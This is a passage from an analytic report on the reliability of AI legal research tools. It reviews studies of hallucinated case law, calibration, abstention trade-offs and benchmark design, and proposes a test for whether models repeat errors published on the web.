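### Looking for evidence against a unanimous answer

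A system can also search for documents that contradict its answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model answer medical exam questions eight times each. On 746 questions from the MedQA test, all eight answers agreed from the start, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a harder test, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

The researchers then had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer and reconsider the question with the documents it found. Across three tests, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had been right. The documents caused the changes, since telling the model to play devil's advocate without them changed none of the MedQA answers.

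A changed answer is still only a weak sign that the original was wrong. In a version with neutral instructions, the documents changed 12.0% of the wrong MedQA answers and 3.6% of the right ones, or about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. Most of the changed answers had therefore been right. For the Pennsylvania question, the same kind of search might find Montgomery McCracken's guide, which states that no statewide rule exists.

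### The cost of declining to answer

Wang and colleagues combined the search with a measure of whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score was low. They used questions with known answers to set a cutoff that should keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The table shows their average results applied to the 746 unanimous questions.

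| Error limit | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.4% | none lost |
| 15% | 55% | 9.0% | 4.3 |
| 10%, with more questions to set the cutoff | 22% | 6.5% | 5.5 |

Declining at random would lose about 6.5 right answers for each error avoided, so the system did better than chance but still lost many right answers for each error it avoided. The 15% limit is also less demanding than it looks, because the error rate was already below 15% when the system answered everything. In the 100-question example, declining the flagged answers would lose only 10 right answers to avoid 15 errors, but the example assumes a much better check than any tested here.

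The trade-off may be worthwhile in medicine. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had trained in using AI.

Current models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% incorrectly and declined about 9%. Each wrong answer loses one point, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A lawyer would want a much higher threshold. A model with about one billion parameters had the lowest rate of wrong guesses, 1%, but a model can achieve a low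 rate by declining most questions, so the rate means little without the share of right answers.

### Reporting disagreement and unchecked answers

A system can show the reader that its sources or samples disagree instead of declining to answer. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so a list of every model's answer would almost always include the right one. But the reader would still have to choose, and the list might include most of the options. Reporting disagreement also doesn't help when every source repeats the same error.

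A system can instead lower its confidence whenever it has not checked a primary text. This rule works even for unanimous answers because it depends on what the system has read, not on how often the model repeats an answer. The rule seems not to have been tested in published work, but the 100-question example suggests the adjustment doesn't have to be exact. If the developer set confidence in the flagged answers at 60% instead of the correct 40%, the Brier score would be 0.117, still well below the 0.16 for a flat 80%.

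The reduction in confidence for an unchecked answer should be based on an audit that compares error rates for checked and unchecked answers to the same kind of question. Lowering confidence in every unchecked answer by the same amount would make the system needlessly doubtful about well-known facts, and readers might learn to ignore the warnings.

The rule also needs a different form for negative answers. No primary text states that Pennsylvania lacks a disclosure mandate, so a strict version of the rule would mark down the correct answer. The developer could count a search of the state's published court rules as a check and have the system report its date and any courts the search did not cover.

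## Testing legal answers against cases and statutes

To base confidence on audited error rates, a developer first has to check a system's answers against the law. The check should also show where a wrong answer came from, because relying on a careless blog post requires a different fix from misreading a court order.

### Building a test set

A test made up of famous cases would overstate a model's accuracy on legal questions in general. The tester can avoid this by sampling separately by court, period and prominence. With three levels of court, three periods and two degrees of prominence, 20 questions in each of the 18 groups make 360. If the error rate is about 20%, the margin of error is 4 percentage points for the whole test, 7 for one level of court and 18 for a single group. A test of this size is large enough to compare trial courts with appeal courts, but it gives only a rough estimate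 for obscure trial-court cases from one period.

Random sampling will rarely pick up points of law that popular summaries get wrong, so the tester has to add them. The Pennsylvania disclosure rule and the *Santa Clara* headnote would both qualify. The set also needs questions that a system would get wrong by relying on a primary text alone, such as whether the US Constitution protects a right to abortion, and questions whose correct answer is that no rule exists. Without these, a system could score well by always quoting the most official text it finds.

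Every answer in the key needs a date because the law can change. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked an AI tool in spring 2024 whether a domestic-violence restraining order could bar someone from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Texas. They marked its answer of yes wrong because the circuit court had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024. The researchers also kept half of their questions private so that later models can't learn the answers.

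### Five separate scores

For each answer, the tester records five things:

- *Existence*: the cited authority is real. A database search can settle this.
- *Force*: the rule was still good law on the date in the key. A citator helps here.
- *Jurisdiction*: the authority binds the court in question. A judge's order on AI disclosure covers only that judge's cases.
- *Support*: the authority contains what the answer attributes to it. Someone has to read the passage.
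- *Correctness*: the answer itself is right.

If the system cites a secondary source, the tester applies the same checks to the law that the source describes.

An answer can pass some of these checks and still mislead. In a trial before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions. Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs*. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that described the *Casey* test and that no court had overturned. The answer passes the checks for existence and support, and a citator search for *Reynolds* would show no problem. The tester has to follow *Reynolds* back to *Casey* to find that the rule is no longer law.

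The tester should report the share of answers that pass all five checks along with the separate scores, because an average of the scores doesn't show how many answers a lawyer could safely use. If a system passes each check on 95% of its answers, the share that passes all five could be as low as 75%, if no answer fails more than one check, or as high as 95%, if the same answers fail every check.

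### What early models knew about case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of public models on American case law. They drew 5,000 published cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts, where trials take place. They put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, none of which could look anything up. On questions with a recorded answer, the error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

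The table gives GPT-4's error rates when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is one case that it cites? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Did it affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
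| Is it a real case? | 18% | 13% | 5% |

Across all models and tasks, error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. GPT-4's last two rows show the reverse, possibly because Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as errors. When they asked GPT-4 for a quotation without giving examples, its error rate was 31% for Supreme Court cases but only 0.1% for district court cases. The model had almost certainly declined to quote the obscure cases, since its error rate rose to 74% when the prompt included examples. A test should therefore report refusals separately.

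The models also accepted false premises. The researchers took 1,000 cases that the Supreme Court had never overruled and asked the models what year each one was overruled. GPT-4 supplied a year for 53% of them, GPT-3.5 for 82% and PaLM 2 for all. Llama 2 did so for only 3%, but it also rejected true premises and often denied that real cases existed. When the Court had overruled a case, GPT-4 gave the wrong year 73% to 81% of the time.

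Dahl and colleagues measured each model's confidence by sampling ten more answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the model's main answer. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2. PaLM 2 was the best calibrated but not the most accurate.

No database had the answers to five harder questions, such as what a case held. The researchers asked each question twice and counted contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding of 60% of Supreme Court cases. It contradicted itself about what happened after the decision in only 8% of cases, because it usually said the litigation had ended there, which is often false. Like other methods based on repeated sampling, this one would miss most propagated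 errors.

### Why famous cases got better answers

For Supreme Court cases, the models' error rates fell as the cases became more prominent, and for three of the four models they fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. The obvious explanation is that the training data contain more text about prominent cases. The strong link between frequency and accuracy in the OLMo models supports this, but Dahl and colleagues did not count training documents, and other causes would produce some of the same results.

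One is guessing. The citation in the question gave away every Supreme Court case, because the Court has its own series of volumes. An appeals case could come from any of 13 courts and a district court case from any of 94. If a model knows the court in a share *k* of cases and otherwise guesses at random among *n* courts, its accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

After correcting for guessing, GPT-4's accuracy of 50.9% for appeals courts and 16.9% for district courts implies that it knew 46.8% and 16.0% of the answers. Guessing explains its perfect score on the Supreme Court, but almost none of the gap between appeals and district courts.

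A model's tendency to repeat certain names could also affect its accuracy. Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story as an opinion's author far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean. If famous justices wrote more of the famous opinions, a model that defaults to famous names will be right more often about those cases, even if it has learned nothing about them.

The regional results only partly fit the explanation. The models did best on cases from the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits, and the first three are especially influential. But they did worst on cases from the D.C. Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most influential. Accuracy peaked for cases from the 1950s and 1960s and was lowest for the oldest and newest ones. New cases have had little time to attract commentary, but some may also have been decided after the training data was collected.

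Even if exposure is the cause, the study doesn't show whether secondary sources provided it. Dahl and colleagues measured a case's prominence by how often other court opinions cite it, and those opinions are primary sources. A researcher with an open training corpus could count each case's mentions in opinions and in commentary separately, then compare cases from the same court and decade that judges cite equally often but commentators discuss unequally. If commentary matters, the model should answer more accurately about the cases with more commentary. Retraining a model without the commentary would be a stronger test.

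### Commercial research tools

Companies that sell legal databases have added retrieval to language models and advertised that this stops the models from inventing cases. Magesh and colleagues tested three such tools in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's parent company Thomson Reuters, searches only articles written by the company's lawyers, which are mostly secondary sources.

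The researchers registered 202 questions in advance: 80 on general legal research, 70 on matters that vary by place or time, 22 with false premises and 30 on simple facts. They graded every answer by hand. A second check of 48 answers matched the first grades 85% of the time (kappa 0.77).

The researchers distinguish wrong answers from unsupported ones. For example, they grade the correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage as accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the point, and as incomplete if it cites nothing. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, they call it "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination, as they do every false statement.

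| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete or refused | Wrong or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all gave wrong or misgrounded answers less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI kept its error rate low mainly by not giving full answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, 46% of its answers were wrong or misgrounded, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

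Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, its error rate would rise from 17% to about 26% if its answers were as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the difference between their error rates.

Magesh and colleagues also looked for causes by comparing the answers with the documents that each tool had retrieved. They found inapplicable authority in 38% of the errors by Lexis+ AI, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's, or 6% to 8% of all questions for each tool. Inapplicable authority means a source that is from the wrong court, place or statute, or that a court has overruled. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's errors. One of these was a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which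 no state court can do.

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". After the tests, it released a new version and wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". That promise covers only one of the five scores, existence. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after they published their first results. It also published a response that cited about 90% accuracy in its own testing.

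### Scoring the quality of citations

A later evaluation, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), graded citations as well as answers. Law firms contributed 200 research questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians scored responses from three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), from ChatGPT with web search, and from practising lawyers who worked without generative AI. The graders did not know who had written each response. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total, the relevance and validity of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

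The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. The products were almost equally accurate, with the legal ones at 78% to 81% and ChatGPT at 80%. On citations, the legal products averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT, which did better only on questions that needed the latest information. Access to a legal database seems to have improved citations more than accuracy.

Vals AI gave credit for valid secondary sources, which suits a test of how models weigh sources. But its total score can hide invalid citations. A correct, well-presented answer whose citations are all invalid would earn 60%, more than the 50% for a wrong answer with perfect citations, and a lawyer couldn't tell from either score what to check. The prompts also named the jurisdiction to search, so models didn't have to identify it themselves. Scores were still 14 points lower on average for questions that involved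 several jurisdictions.

The sample of products is also incomplete. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Vendors who expect a poor score have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform.

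### Recognising overruled precedents

Neither evaluation separately tests whether a model can tell if a case is still good law. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes a simple test of this, in which a model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models whole opinions from 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. The median opinion was 17,607 words long.

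Researchers asked each model which case or cases an opinion had overruled, then whether it had overruled a particular case (the correct answer was always yes), and finally whether the earlier case had overruled the later one (always no).

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed a true overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
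| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The last column is weak evidence of understanding. Qwen3 rejected almost every reversed claim, but it also confirmed almost no true ones, so it may have been reluctant to say yes to anything. A better test would add pairs in which the later case discussed the earlier one without overruling it. The two leading models also failed differently on true overrulings. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" 5 times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times. The difference matters in practice because a lawyer would know to keep looking after an "unknown" but not after a wrong "false".

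GPT-5 named the right cases for 82% of the opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. The 35% figure is rough because the older group has only 17 pairs. Some answers counted as mistakes in the first column were partly right, because a model got no credit for naming only one of two overruled cases. Others were impossible, such as Flash-Lite's answer that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case.

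These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 study of Colombian law suggests that newer models may know considerably more law, but it asked models to choose from a list of options, which is easier than finding valid authority. A research tool can avoid much of the problem by looking up each case in a citator.

### Propagated errors and fabrications in the results

The overall error rates combine propagated errors with fabrications, but some individual examples can be classified as one or the other. The undue-burden answer from Lexis+ AI was a propagated error, because *Reynolds* did describe the outdated test. Westlaw's tool made a similar error when it stated, without a citation, an exception to a rule about courts' powers. The wording came from a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool hides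 citations to cases with a warning flag but keeps the sentences it took from them, which would remove the reader's best clue to the error.

Many other errors were fabrications that cited real documents. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. In three of the four published examples from Ask Practical Law AI, the cited article had the law right and the tool misreported it. One answer applied the undue-burden test while citing three articles that discussed the test's reversal. Better secondary sources would not have helped, because the model failed to use the good ones it had.

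The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each kind of error occurs. None of the evaluations measures propagated errors directly, because none compares questions that secondary sources get right with questions they get wrong.

### A direct test for propagated errors

Such a comparison could work as follows:

1. Find points of law on which several web pages made the same mistake before the model's training data ends.
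2. Match each one with a point that secondary pages state correctly, from a similar court and period and with about as many pages.
3. For each matched point, write down an equivalent mistake that nobody has published. If the published error turned "should" into "must", the invented one makes the same change to another rule.
4. Ask the model every question without documents, then again with the primary text.
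5. Count how often it gives the published mistake and how often the invented one.

The invented mistakes show how often the model would make such mistakes without a source that contains them. Suppose the model repeats the published mistake in 30 of 100 matched pairs and makes the invented one in 8, including 4 where it makes both. The difference of 22 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 12 to 32, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

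The table gives hypothetical results and what each would suggest.

| Published mistake, without and with the text | Invented mistake, without and with the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, then 3% | 8%, then 3% | The model learned the error, but the primary text corrects it |
| 30%, then 25% | 8%, then 3% | The model learned the error and prefers it to the text |
| 30%, then 25% | 28%, then 25% | The model misreads this kind of rule, whatever others wrote |
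| 8%, then 3% | 8%, then 3% | The model discounted the error or never learned it |

Retrieval would fix the first problem but not the second. The matching may be imperfect, since commentators probably make more mistakes about confusing rules, which models could get wrong even without the commentary. Testing an older model, trained before the mistake appeared online, would help rule this out. If only the newer model repeats the mistake, the web pages are the more likely cause.

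A further round should give the model both a mistaken page and the primary text, as a search engine might. Another should give it an overruled opinion along with an accurate summary of the later law. A model that always trusts the primary text would pass the first of these rounds but fail the second.

Finding enough mistakes would take the most work. If one claim in six were wrong, as in medical journals, and a tenth of the wrong claims appeared on several sites, an auditor would have to check about 6,000 claims to find 100 repeated mistakes. It would take less work to start with overruled cases from a citator and search for web pages that still present them as good law.

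### Wikipedia and Irish judges

Secondary summaries influence human legal reasoning too. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a randomised experiment in Ireland, where few court decisions had Wikipedia articles. Law students and faculty wrote articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers published a random selection and held back the rest, so that the two groups of cases would otherwise differ only by chance.

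Judges then cited the cases with published Wikipedia articles more often, and discussed them in language similar to that of the articles. According to MIT News, the increase in citations came mainly from the High Court and was mostly absent from the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. The researchers suspect that judges and clerks with heavier workloads rely more on Wikipedia.

The experiment measured the articles' influence, not their accuracy. The students who wrote them had access to a university law library and were supervised by faculty, so the articles were unlikely to mislead anyone. But readers couldn't know that, because Wikipedia doesn't show whether a contributor has any legal training. A judge who trusted these articles might also have trusted a carelessly written one, and its account of a case could then have entered a court opinion, which later lawyers and models would treat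 as primary authority.

The same design could show how commentary affects language models. Researchers could write accurate articles about obscure cases, publish a random half and wait for developers to train new models on the web. If those models then answered questions more accurately about the cases whose articles were published, the commentary would be the cause. Comparing famous and obscure cases can't establish this.
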